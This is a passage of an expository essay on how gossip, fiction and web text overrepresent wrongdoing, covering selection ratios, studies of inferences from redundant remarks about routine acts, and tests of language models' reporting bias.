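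In countries where people expected strangers to return more wallets, employees generally reported more. The correlation across the 40 countries was 0.62 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Smaller tests by the magazine *Reader's Digest* gave correlations of 0.71 in 1996 but only 0.19 in 2018, when it dropped wallets in one city in each of 16 countries. Experience may therefore give people a fair idea of whether their country is more honest than others, even if they underestimate how honest it is.

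The Nordic countries have the highest expected and actual rates of wallet return, though Helliwell and colleagues report that people there are especially likely to underestimate the actual rate. These countries also publish many crime novels, but people's high expectations suggest that they don't learn about strangers mainly from those novels. If they did, they should expect fewer wallets back than almost anyone else.

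## Working back from stories to real frequencies

The pharmacist's dinner stories are a poor sample of her customers, but someone who knew how she chose them could correct for it. The figure they would need is the selection ratio, which is how many times likelier she is to tell of a breach than of an act of routine decency. The model is short:

*odds in stories = odds in life ÷ selection ratio*

If 98 dealings in a hundred are honest and two are not, the odds of honest to dishonest dealings are 49 to 1. The number of honest dealings in stories is the number in life multiplied by the chance that somebody tells of one, and the same holds for dishonest dealings. Dividing the honest number by the dishonest one gives the odds in stories. These equal the odds in life divided by the selection ratio, which is how many times more likely people are to tell of a dishonest dealing than an honest one.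 Multiplying the odds in stories by that ratio therefore gives the odds in life.

### A town with 10,000 dealings

In an invented town called Averley, people buy, sell, lend and borrow 10,000 times a year. Of these dealings, 9,800 are honest and 200 are dishonest. People tell stories about one in 1,000 honest dealings and one in 10 dishonest ones, so the selection ratio is 100. Averley's stories therefore contain about 10 honest dealings and 20 dishonest ones.

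A literal reader takes frequencies in stories as frequencies in life, in effect assuming that honest and dishonest dealings are equally likely to be told. She concludes that about a third of dealings in Averley are honest. A correcting reader allows for the way tellers choose. If she knows that dishonest dealings are 100 times as likely to be told as honest ones, she multiplies the odds of honesty in the stories (9.8 to 20) by 100 and gets 49 to 1, which is the true figure of 98%.

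Readers need to know how much stories exaggerate wrongdoing, not only that they do. Suppose trusting someone in Averley gains 1 when they honour the trust and loses 5 when they betray it. If *p* is the share of dealings that are honest, the average result is *p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above five-sixths, or 83.3%.

| Ratio the reader assumes | Estimated share of honest dealings | Expected result of trusting | Decision |
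|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (literal reader) | 33% | −3.03 | Refuse |
| 10 | 83.1% | −0.02 | Refuse |
| 100 (correct) | 98% | +0.88 | Trust |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | +0.99 | Trust |

Someone who assumes a ratio of 10 narrowly decides against trading, but would trade if she assumed 11. Trusting people in Averley actually gains 0.88 on average, so she and the literal reader both lose by refusing. They may never find out, because people who refuse to trade don't meet the honest traders who would change their minds.

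Correcting too much is also dangerous. If a betrayal meant losing 100 instead of 5, trusting people in Averley would lose about 1 per dealing on average. A reader who knew the true ratio would refuse to trust them, but a reader who assumed a ratio of 1,000 would expect to gain about 0.8 per dealing and go ahead.

### What patients leave out

Doctors make a similar correction when they listen to patients. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot and Shachter, 2013) proposes a way to build it into diagnostic programs. Its version of the selection ratio is the chance that a patient with a symptom will mention it, divided by the chance that a patient without the symptom will say he doesn't have it. In one example, a patient with a rash has a 95% chance of mentioning it and a patient without one has a 19% chance of saying so, which gives a ratio of five.

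With these figures, what a patient doesn't mention also counts as evidence. Suppose a man asked what is bothering him says he has a rash. A doctor would assume that he would have mentioned a bad headache, but a program that treats everything he didn't mention as unknown may go on to ask about migraine. Peot and Shachter entered three symptoms of a compressed nerve at the elbow and found that allowing for what a patient would probably have mentioned cut the probabilities of competing disorders by a factor of more than ten.

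In both medicine and storytelling, what goes unmentioned is usually normal. A patient who doesn't mention his head probably has no headache, and a customer in a story probably paid even if the story doesn't say so. Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues take a similar approach to news articles and web pages in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*. They treat what writers leave out as an unusual kind of missing data, in which a fact is more likely to be missing if the reader could have inferred it.

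However, Peot and Shachter had information that someone with only stories lacks. They tested their method on a program that a hand surgeon had designed for his own clinic, and the program already contained estimates of how common each disorder was there. More than three-quarters of his patients, for example, had carpal tunnel syndrome.

### Different towns, the same stories

Without some outside figure, the problem has no single answer. A reader of Averley's stories has only one number, the odds of 0.49 to 1, from which to work out both the base rate and the selection ratio, so every row of the table fits the thirty stories equally well. Averley might be an honest town whose people prefer to tell stories about bad conduct, or a dishonest town whose people are equally likely to report good and bad conduct. A million stories would give a more precise estimate of the odds but would not show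 which description is right. Even a reader who knew that there had been 10,000 dealings could say only that at least ten were honest and at least twenty were not.

Labov's theory makes the problem harder. If rarer events are more tellable, the selection ratio must change with the base rate. In another invented town, Corsby, only half of all dealings are honest. Cheating is so common there that people are only twice as likely to tell of a dishonest dealing as of an honest one. Corsby's stories therefore contain one honest dealing for every two dishonest ones, nearly the same mix as Averley's. If the selection ratio always rose in proportion to the odds of honesty, every town would produce the same mix, and we could learn nothing about a town's honesty from it. Real tellers are unlikely to be that consistent, but any tendency to favor rarer events makes the stories from honest and dishonest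 places more alike.

The ratio also grows with each retelling. If each of three people in a chain is ten times as likely to pass on a breach as an honest act, the ratio is 1,000 for whoever hears the story from the third. A neighbour and a stranger in another country may therefore need to apply very different corrections to stories from the same town.

### Clues inside a story

The way people in Averley and Corsby tell their stories might still distinguish the towns, even if counting the stories does not. A woman in Averley could mention in passing that she had lent a stranger her ladder, but in Corsby, where people would think this foolish, she would have to explain why she did it. As in Labov's orientations, what a teller leaves unexplained is probably something her listeners consider normal.

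Characters' actions also show what they expected. Harold Shambaugh turned his back on a man he had just shoved, so he presumably didn't expect the man to cut his throat. After telling the story, he told Labov he had learned that the next time he shoved someone, he should stand up and hit him. Small words can show expectations too. If someone says, "I left my bag on the train, but nobody handed it in," the "but" shows that she thought somebody would. Excuses show that there is a rule, since a man who explains at length why he still has his neighbour's ladder believes he ought to have returned it.

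These clues reveal what people expect, but "expect" can mean predict or demand. A woman whose builder turns up three weeks late may be furious without being surprised. Her anger shows that she thinks builders should be punctual, but not that she thinks they usually are.

Surprise is a better guide to frequency than anger or excuses, because it reflects what someone expected. But tellers have a reason to exaggerate their surprise to make the story more worth hearing, and people's expectations can be wrong, as they were about lost wallets in Toronto. Surprise is also a very rough measure. A woman who is astonished that a trader cheated her might live in a town where 90% of dealings are honest or one where 99.9% are. If being cheated does a hundred times as much harm as an honest dealing does good, trusting people makes sense only in the second town.

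A better clue is conduct that would have ruined someone if they had badly misjudged other people. Examples are the farmer who leaves eggs at her gate and a shopkeeper who has given her customers credit for thirty years and is still in business. The shopkeeper's profit margins, though, may have let her absorb quite a few bad debts.

Tellers also reveal how selective they are by what they mention. Peot and Shachter showed how a program could learn this about a patient during an interview. A patient who volunteers that he has no fever and no headache is less selective than one who lists only his complaints. Similarly, an aunt who reports that her bus came on time and the driver waited for an old man may be a tedious storyteller, but her stories are closer to a fair sample of what happened to her.

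### People who never existed

The model so far depends on the assumption that events happen and people then choose which to tell. This assumption is weakest for fiction. A novelist who writes about a swindle hasn't picked it from 10,000 real dealings, so there is no probability of telling to put into the formula.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) objected to people answering questions about artificial intelligence by citing *The Terminator*. He conceded that readers could try to correct for fiction's particular distortions, but argued that this is not enough, because a storyteller has to settle on one version of events and can't say "I don't know". As an example of what a story can't do, he described a hero entering an alien spacecraft with a weapon that was a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability.

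Yudkowsky admitted to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether brain-computer links would make people more intelligent, somebody mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone who had never existed. He concluded that Vinge's choice could count as only weak evidence of what Vinge thought, since Vinge might have made it for reasons unrelated to his best forecast.

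A reader can still divide the odds of honesty in life by the odds in novels, but the result is a selection ratio only by analogy. It would describe the gap between novels and life without explaining it, and there would be no reason to expect it to stay constant. If dishonest dealings in Averley doubled to 400 and people's habits of telling stayed the same, gossip would contain about 40 of them instead of 20. But a detective novelist needs a murder in every book, however many murders there were that year. A reader therefore can't safely use a ratio calculated for one genre or decade to correct another.

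Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for things that nobody has seen, such as the distant future. A novelist who writes about shopkeepers has met quite a few. If payment doesn't matter to the plot, she will probably have her characters pay for a taxi in the usual way, because readers would wonder why they hadn't. Such details are fairly good evidence of what she and her readers regard as normal, but like the clues in true stories, they don't show how often real passengers pay.

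### Evidence from outside

The simplest way to fix the ratio is to ask the teller a closed question. Peot and Shachter distinguish open questions, such as "What brings you to the doctor today?", from closed ones, such as whether the patient has a fever. A closed question removes the effect of the patient's preferences, because he no longer chooses which symptom to talk about. The pharmacist's family would learn more about the base rate by asking her how many people she served and how many of them tried to cheat her than by listening to a year of her stories.

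If nobody can ask people directly, a second witness may help. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins, in which the buyer and seller could each post a comment on the other. About 99% of the comments were positive. They proved that, in general, you can't work out from such comments how satisfied traders were, because different combinations of experiences and reporting habits would produce the same comments. To get a unique answer, they assumed that traders either reported truthfully or said nothing, and they included the cases where a trader left no comment.

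In their data, sellers were more often silent when something had gone wrong for the buyer. They posted nothing in about 16% of the sales where the buyer left a positive comment, but in 44% of those with a neutral or negative one. The researchers compared patterns like this to estimate how often traders kept quiet after each kind of experience. A seller may also stay silent because of what the buyer wrote, so their fullest model used the timing of the comments to allow for that. By that model's estimate, 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly unhappy and 0.7% were very unhappy.

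Unlike gossip, then, eBay's comments overrepresent good experiences. In a simpler version of the model, satisfied buyers posted a comment 82% of the time and mildly dissatisfied ones less than 2% of the time. Very dissatisfied buyers posted 41% of the time, though that figure could be anywhere from 22% to 77%. Anyone who took the comments at face value would be too trusting, and anyone who corrected them as if they were gossip would be even more trusting. The figures don't measure honesty directly, because some unhappy buyers had misunderstood how eBay works.

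The company's own records provide a separate check. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that 0.39% of 44 million American transactions in October 2011 received negative feedback, but 1% led to a formal dispute. Even if every negative comment came from a disputed sale, about six disputes in ten led to no negative feedback. One suggested reason is that a buyer who complains publicly risks harassment or a lawsuit.

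A biased set of reports may do little harm to readers who know how it is biased. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) used a survey and eBay's records to calibrate a model of how buyers learn about sellers. They estimated that after 25 transactions, buyers could identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, despite the bias in the ratings.

The nearest thing to such a check for ordinary conversation is *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014). The researchers signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral in the past hour. They were more likely to report doing or receiving a moral act than an immoral one, but they heard about immoral acts more than twice as often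 as moral ones. If the people they heard about behaved much like the people they dealt with, the selection ratio was greater than two.

That inference is shaky. Participants may have flattered themselves. The psychologist Jesse Graham, quoted in Pacific Standard, suggested that moral life consists largely of noting one's own good deeds and gossiping about other people's bad ones. But this can't explain why participants also received more good acts than bad. A bigger problem is that they heard about some acts through other channels, such as social media, and those acts may have involved people quite unlike their neighbours.

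The study also covered only acts that people considered moral or immoral. Hardly anyone would have reported paying for a sandwich. The selection ratio for routine decency is therefore probably much higher than two, but to measure it, researchers would have to observe people's dealings over a day and then record which ones they talked about later.

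## What readers infer when a routine act is mentioned

When a story mentions a routine act, readers may make an atypicality inference, concluding that the act is unusual for that person or place. Grice's example of the friend who hasn't been to prison yet suggests this problem. It may make it difficult for writers to correct the omission of routine decency by including more of it. If a novelist has every character pay for lunch and return every borrowed ladder, readers may conclude that such behavior is unusual for those characters or their community.

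### John pays the cashier

Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, looked for this effect with 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one, John, who often goes to the grocery store round the corner, comes home with his shopping and tells his roommate Susan about the trip. Susan tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers were asked how often John usually pays the cashier when he goes shopping, and answered by clicking on a line from "Never" to "Always", scored from 0 to 100.

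Other readers rated John without seeing Susan's remark, so the difference between the two sets of ratings measures the remark's effect. The researchers ran three experiments with 700 people each, changing only how the speaker made the remark.

| Wording of the remark | Average rating without it | Average rating with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
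| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

These are averages for all 24 stories. Even after the exclamation mark, the average rating was much closer to "Always" than to "Never", so Kravtchenko and Demberg's description of readers as inferring that John does not usually pay is too strong for the average reader. Some readers may have changed their minds a great deal and others not at all.

An exclamation mark doesn't make every act seem rare. When Susan said "He got some apples!", readers' estimates of how often John buys apples barely changed. In the two versions without an exclamation mark, the estimates rose by three to five points. Readers don't assume that a shopper will buy apples, so they learned something about John's tastes from the remark.

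The effect also disappeared when the story gave readers a reason for the remark. In another version, John is typically broke and doesn't usually pay at the store. Readers of that version rated him at 48 without the exclamatory remark and 46 with it.

When the researchers compared individual stories, they found that the drop grew gradually with how much people took the act for granted. This is a problem for anyone who wants to portray routine decency, because the more dependable a kind of good conduct is, the more doubt mentioning it may raise.

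The researchers used only acts that a person could skip. Nobody can play tennis without a racket, so a reader who hears that a player used one can't infer that he usually doesn't. People can nearly always skip routine acts of decency, such as paying before they leave, so a reader who hears of one could infer that the person usually doesn't do it.

### From a redundant remark to a doubt

The reasoning seems to go like this:

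1. The reader's script for shopping already includes paying, so Susan's remark adds nothing.
2. The reader assumes that Susan had a reason for making it.
3. The remark would be worth making if John often failed to pay, so the reader lowers her estimate of how often he does.
4. She may then look for an explanation, such as that John is short of money.

Slider ratings can't show whether readers go through these steps, so Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) asked people to explain their ratings in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* Liu and Demberg (2026) used 1,056 of these explanations, from 193 people, in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*. In half of the explanations the reader drew the inference, in 43% the reader treated the act as normal, and in about 7% the reader considered the inference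 but rejected it. The share of readers who drew it ranged from 15% for one story to 71% for another.

The researchers counted even very mild doubts as atypicality inferences. In one story, Mary, a journalist, goes to a restaurant after her interviews, and a friend reports, "She ate there!" One participant whose answer was counted put the chance that Mary usually eats at restaurants at 82, explaining that people normally do, although one could go just for a drink. The 50% therefore includes people who were only slightly less sure of the usual assumption.

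Liu and Demberg also built a computer model of how readers draw this inference. Its simulated reader first takes the remark literally, finds it redundant and tries other interpretations, giving less weight to those that fail. It stops when it finds one that makes the remark informative, or when it reaches the limit of its persistence and draws no inference. People who scored higher on a test of visual puzzles had been more likely to draw the inference, so Liu and Demberg set each simulated reader's persistence from a participant's score. This model improved their predictions of people's answers, which suggests that readers who try harder to make sense of a story are more likely to doubt John, though a different process could produce the same pattern.

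Emphasis may matter because readers overlook plain statements of the obvious, much as Bower's readers confused stated steps with implied ones. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that an exclamation mark or an "oh yeah" makes a reader notice and remember the remark. If "He paid the cashier" has neither, readers may not distinguish it from what the script already implies.

A reader who had never heard of shopping would have no script to merge with the statement that John paid, so she would learn just that, much as other readers learned that he bought apples. The inference therefore misleads readers who already know how shopping works.

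### Marbles that may not be marbles

Susan's remark could also change what a reader believes about the shop. The reader might infer, for example, that it lets regular customers run up a bill. Kravtchenko and Demberg asked only about John, but in earlier experiments people revised their beliefs about a whole situation.

In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) told people about events such as John throwing fifteen marbles into a pool. A witness then said, "Some of the marbles sank." Marbles almost always sink, yet participants generally concluded that some of these had not. Their prior expectations had only a small effect on their answers.

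A standard model of conversation can't explain this. In that model, a listener works out what would have led an informative speaker to choose those words. A speaker who saw every marble sink should have said "all". But a listener who was already nearly certain that all the marbles would sink should trust that knowledge over one odd word choice, and still believe that all fifteen sank.

Degen and colleagues let the listener consider that the situation might be abnormal, or "wonky", for example because the marbles were hollow plastic. In a wonky situation, she sets aside her usual expectations and treats every number of sunken marbles from zero to fifteen as equally likely. She then asks which kind of situation better explains the remark. "Some" is a strange word if all the marbles almost certainly sank, but a natural one if any number might have.

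Suppose a listener is 95% sure that all fifteen marbles will sink, and divides the remaining 5% evenly among the other results. With the settings at which the revised model best fits people's answers, the two models give very different results when she hears "some":

| | Standard model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all fifteen sank | 91% | 33% |
| Chance that the situation is abnormal | Not considered | 64% |

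The revised model fits well partly because it assumes that, before anyone speaks, the listener thinks the situation is as likely to be abnormal as normal. Most people would think abnormal marbles less likely than that. But Degen and colleagues also asked sixty other people how likely it was that the objects were normal, and their answers closely followed the model's predictions.

The witness says less than people expect and Susan says more, but in both cases listeners change a background belief to make sense of an odd remark. If a story set in an unfamiliar town mentions that John paid, a reader might therefore doubt the townspeople instead of John and suspect that they often don't pay. The cashier experiments did not test this inference, but it would be a worse mistake than doubting John because it would apply to everyone in the town.

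A reader who corrects for the ordinary decency that stories leave out would conclude nearly the opposite, since she takes each honest dealing in Averley's stories to stand for many more in life. That works if tellers pick honest dealings more or less at random. But if a teller mentions one because it was surprising, it may be a sign that honesty is scarce. To decide between these readings, she has to guess why the teller mentioned it.

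### A speaker who always says too much

A third possible inference is that Susan, the speaker, is tiresome. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World* (He and Kaiser) explores models in which a listener can revise her beliefs about the world, the speaker's rationality, or both.

There is some evidence that people do judge the speaker. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a 2011 experiment in which Grodner and Sedivy tracked people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions. When someone says "pick up the tall cup", listeners normally assume that "tall" distinguishes it from a short one, and they find the tall cup sooner if a short one is also there. They showed no sign of this advantage with a speaker who kept giving needless descriptions. However, the experimenters had also told them that this speaker had an impairment affecting language, and the speaker called objects by the wrong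 names, so the needless descriptions may not have been the only cause. Few researchers had repeated the result before *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability* revisited it and, as its title indicates, also found that the speaker's reliability matters.

Readers may make the same allowance for a narrator. Nicholson Baker describes so many ordinary things in *The Mezzanine* that readers are unlikely to infer from a mention of shoelaces that his office worker usually goes without them.

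### When a mention makes decency seem commoner

In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested 575 people using a sample of 450 everyday situations, and part of their result contradicts the cashier experiments. In one dialogue, a woman tells a friend that Anahita thanked her boss. Some participants then read "She meant it", some read "And hey, guess what, she meant it!", and others read neither. All of them rated how likely Anahita is, in general, to mean it when she thanks her boss.

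For routine acts like this one, the "guess what" version tended to lower the ratings, as the cashier experiments would suggest, but the plain version tended to raise them. Chi and colleagues suspect that the longer stories in the earlier research, which mention how often characters do things, prompted readers to think about what was typical.

The acts may also have differed. Chi and colleagues accepted an act as typical if at least two of three raters called it likely, a fairly lenient standard. Sincere thanks are less certain than payment at a till, and Kravtchenko and Demberg had found that mentioning a less certain act lowers its ratings less and can even raise them. The plain remark lowered ratings in their study by only about five points, so the two sets of results are closer than they seem. A flat statement that somebody behaved decently probably does little harm, and it may do some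 good.

Emphasis seems riskier for decency than for other routine acts. Chi and colleagues labelled cases "snarky" when doubting that the person usually does the act would imply something bad about them. If Anahita doesn't usually mean her thanks, for instance, she is insincere. "Guess what" lowered the ratings more in these cases. Snarky cases include signs of incompetence as well as bad behaviour, but routine decency fits well because people think less of someone who fails at it.

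### What language models make of it

The first tests suggested that language models don't draw the inference. In *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner* (2024), Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg tested two families of models on 24 sets of remarks and found no sign of it.

Chi and colleagues tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in 28 set-ups that varied the model, its size and the way they asked the question. In people, "guess what" had made routine acts seem less likely and unusual acts more likely, and the researchers looked for the same two changes in the models. Only six set-ups reliably showed both, and four of those used larger models that reasoned before answering. Most of the larger models that treated routine acts as less likely did so more strongly in the snarky cases, as people did.

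A reader can't find a remark redundant unless she knows that the act is routine, and many of the other models had trouble with this earlier step. The models often disagreed with people about which acts were routine, and many changed their answers about the same act when the researchers added names and a line of dialogue. Only GPT-5.4, when it reasoned first, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time for both routine and unusual acts.

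A model may therefore take "guess what, she meant it" at face value because it had no firm expectation that people mean their thanks, rather than because it is more trusting. These tests also concern a remark that a model reads while answering a question. Training on thousands of stories in which shoppers pay could have a different effect, since the model might learn only that "paid" often follows "shopping".

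### Ways to show decency without casting doubt

Writers have several ways to include an honest act without making it look like an announcement, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Way of showing the act | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State it plainly | "He paid the cashier." | Tested: a small drop for Kravtchenko and Demberg, a rise for Chi and colleagues |
| Choose an act that readers don't take for granted | A clerk e-mails the owner of a lost wallet | Tested with other acts, such as buying apples: little change or a rise |
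| Give readers a reason to expect the opposite | John, who is usually broke, pays | Tested: no clear further drop |
| Use a narrator who mentions everything | Baker's office worker | Tested only with spoken descriptions of objects |
| Make the act lead to something | John pays, then recognises the cashier as a classmate | Untested; Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest it |
| Add an unexpected detail | John pays in euros instead of dollars | Untested; Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest it |
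| Put it in the background | A woman is counting her change when the lights go out | Untested |
| Describe a habit | "John always paid the cashier." | Untested |

Giving readers a reason to expect the opposite works only in a narrow sense. Once readers learned from the story that John doesn't usually pay, Susan's remark no longer lowered their opinion of him, but that information had already lowered it to 48.

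When a routine act serves the plot, listeners don't have to wonder why it was mentioned, but they may not notice it either. If a pharmacist says, "I was giving a woman her change when a man came in with a forged prescription," the detail about the change explains where she was standing. Her family might remember the forger without noticing the honest customer at all.

A habitual description such as "John always paid the cashier" gives readers little reason to doubt John, but it could make them doubt other people. If a woman says "my accountant has never stolen from me", her listeners may fully trust her accountant but start to worry slightly about their own.

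## Language models tested on common facts and common conduct

Language models learn about people more or less only from text, so researchers can use them to test what a reader would conclude from text alone. Researchers first tested models on simple facts, such as whether people breathe, and later on how people treat each other.

Computer scientists had hoped to give machines common sense by having programs collect facts from huge amounts of text, and they generally assumed that what people often write about is also common in life. One of the first studies to check this assumption, Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), counted how often particular words appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times.

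One of their comparisons involves punctuality, a form of routine decency because arriving when you said you would is a way of keeping your word. Taken literally, the counts would suggest that hardly anyone is punctual. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. The larger figure probably includes remarks such as "it was late, so we went to bed". But Knext, a program that drew general claims from books, news and blogs, also extracted 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 of the claim that a person may be on time.

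For accidents, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with American crash statistics for 2006. The last column of the table gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

By this rough measure, a plane crash drew about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The true ratio could be quite different, since the text also covered other years and countries. Plane crashes are rarer and usually deadlier than car crashes, so the figures can't separate the effects of rarity and severity, the two parts of Labov's reportability. But Gordon and Van Durme thought both matter. A report on a forest fire mentions the homes it destroyed but not the chipmunks it killed, and nobody reports an unusual scratch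 on someone's arm.

Programs that took text at face value could make strange mistakes. According to Douglas Lenat, who led the common-sense project Cyc, the system once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that time was. Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking more closely at what writers take for granted. For example, "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people use money to buy things. A program that could learn from such sentences would infer that customers pay, even if none of its texts described a customer paying.

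### Filling in the blank

Language models seemed likely to do better than programs that counted, because they can combine hints from many sentences. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the scores for possible next words with American statistics on twenty actions and events. By those statistics, an average American takes about 660 million breaths in a lifetime, and about one death in 229 is a murder.

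Each figure in the table is a source's score for being murdered (which also covers the word "killed") divided by its score for breathing. A figure above 1 means murder scored higher.

| Source | Murder score ÷ breathing score |
|---|---|
| Web text | 8.5 |
| BERT | 2.5 |
| GPT-2 | 4.6 |
| RoBERTa | 9.7 |

BERT and GPT-2 partly corrected the text's error on this point, while RoBERTa made the error slightly worse. Across all twenty actions, however, every model's scores were further from real frequencies than the counts in the text were. Shwartz and Choi attribute this mostly to the models overestimating very rare events.

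The models could also turn an ordinary situation into a disaster. Given a prompt about a man turning on a faucet, the largest version of GPT-2 produced "water gushed out of the sink" with one setting and a description of a man's blood spraying everywhere with another. When the prompt was about a man receiving a parking ticket, GPT-2's continuation was that he was arrested.

These tests have a weakness because people seldom write "the person is breathing". A model that predicts text well should give "breathing" a low score in that sentence, even if it would answer correctly when asked whether people breathe. Shwartz and Choi acknowledged that the scores aren't real frequencies, though researchers often use them to judge how plausible a model finds something. The results may therefore show more about what the models learned about writing than about people.

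Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models could use the kind of clue that "but" gives in a story. The models had to choose the likelier outcome of an event, for instance whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. If a girl would normally lose her appetite in this situation, "yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" should sound natural. Adding sentences of this kind usually made the models' choices slightly worse. One model accepted a sentence in which a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. The models linked onions with tears, but the word "not" had little effect on their choices.

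### Green bananas

Colour is a cleaner test, because people can say what colour things usually are. "Green banana" is more than four times as common in Google's digitised books as "yellow banana", since writers seldom need to mention that a banana is yellow. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, paid people online to rate how often 521 familiar objects come in each of eleven colours. They included spinach in every batch and rejected the work of anyone who didn't rate it mostly green.

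Paik and colleagues then had models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the models did no better than a simple count of which colour word most often came before the object's name in books. They also found that models trained on pictures as well as text did better, though reporting bias still affected these models.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material and size. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the researchers concluded that the solution was better data. Text can mislead about colour. In their Wikipedia data, the most common colour for a penguin was blue, because one species is called the blue penguin.

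All these models were small by later standards. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the colour test to much bigger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* The largest version of PaLM had 540 billion adjustable numbers, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The table shows how often each source gave the right colour for the objects with one typical colour.

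| Source | No examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Count of words in books | 44% | – |
| GPT-2 | 40% | – |
| RoBERTa | 43% | – |
| Largest GPT-3 | 71% | 82% |
| Largest PaLM | 53% | 81% |

As the models grew, their answers came to match people's judgments more closely than they matched the text. GPT-3 and PaLM were trained only on text, so they must have learned the usual colour of bananas from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may have depended on the word "most". Writers who mention a green banana are usually describing a particular one, so a model that had learned how people use "most" could give such mentions less weight. It might also have learned the typical colour from longer passages that a count of neighbouring words misses.

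PaLM's improvement after five examples suggests that its answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The examples, which concern other objects, make clear that the answer should be the usual colour without revealing the colour of a banana. Without them, PaLM may have treated the sentence as text to continue rather than a question about the world. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned only the distortions in text.

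### The laptop and the nanny

Good conduct is harder to test than colour, because people sometimes behave badly. Robbing a pharmacist is much rarer than paying her, but it is possible. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom, and checked which sentence each model scored as more probable. They found that models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones than telling possible events from impossible ones.

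In some pairs, a possible event was paired with an impossible one, such as "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher". Five models chose the possible event in 93% to 98% of these pairs. In others, a likely event was paired with a less likely one, such as "the nanny tutored the boy" and "the boy tutored the nanny". The models chose the likelier event in only 74% to 84% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. People's average ratings favoured the expected sentence in all the pairs with an impossible event and 95% of the pairs with an unlikely one. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people.

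A model could also rank every such pair correctly and still be badly wrong about people, because ranking two events is much easier than estimating how often each happens. For example, it might always rate paying as more likely than stealing, yet estimate that one customer in five steals.

Newer evidence on whether scale solves the problem is mixed. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from pictures and their captions. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people standing behind the field. The researchers estimated that only about 0.1% of the captions in one huge web collection described where one thing was in relation to another. Captions also rarely mention what happened before or after the picture, or what isn't in it. Open-source models scored on average 54 percentage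 points below people on questions about such things, and the researchers' projections suggested that more data or bigger models alone would not close the gap.

Kamath and colleagues explain that models learn colours more easily than relations such as "before". A model can apply what it learned from black shoes to a black horse because they are much the same colour, but a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam. Keeping a promise may be closer to "before", since covering a colleague's counter looks little like returning a ladder. Much routine decency also consists of things that don't happen, which people rarely report. Nobody captions a photograph of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots", and the farmer with a tin of egg money doesn't post each day that the money is still there.

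They also found that captions contained two to three times as many mentions of number and position when people were given suitable instructions, and that training on deliberately collected descriptions improved the models. But these models were learning about pictures, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a text-trained model learns about conduct. More direct evidence comes from Chi and colleagues, who found that many recent language models disagreed with people about which acts are routine.

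### How much people give away

Chatbots have overestimated people's generosity in the best-known tests of it, although a model that took text literally should underestimate how well people behave. These tests use the dictator game, in which one participant receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second participant, who has no say. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 such experiments from 12 countries. They gave each set to a chatbot and asked it to predict what 1,000 people in that country would do.

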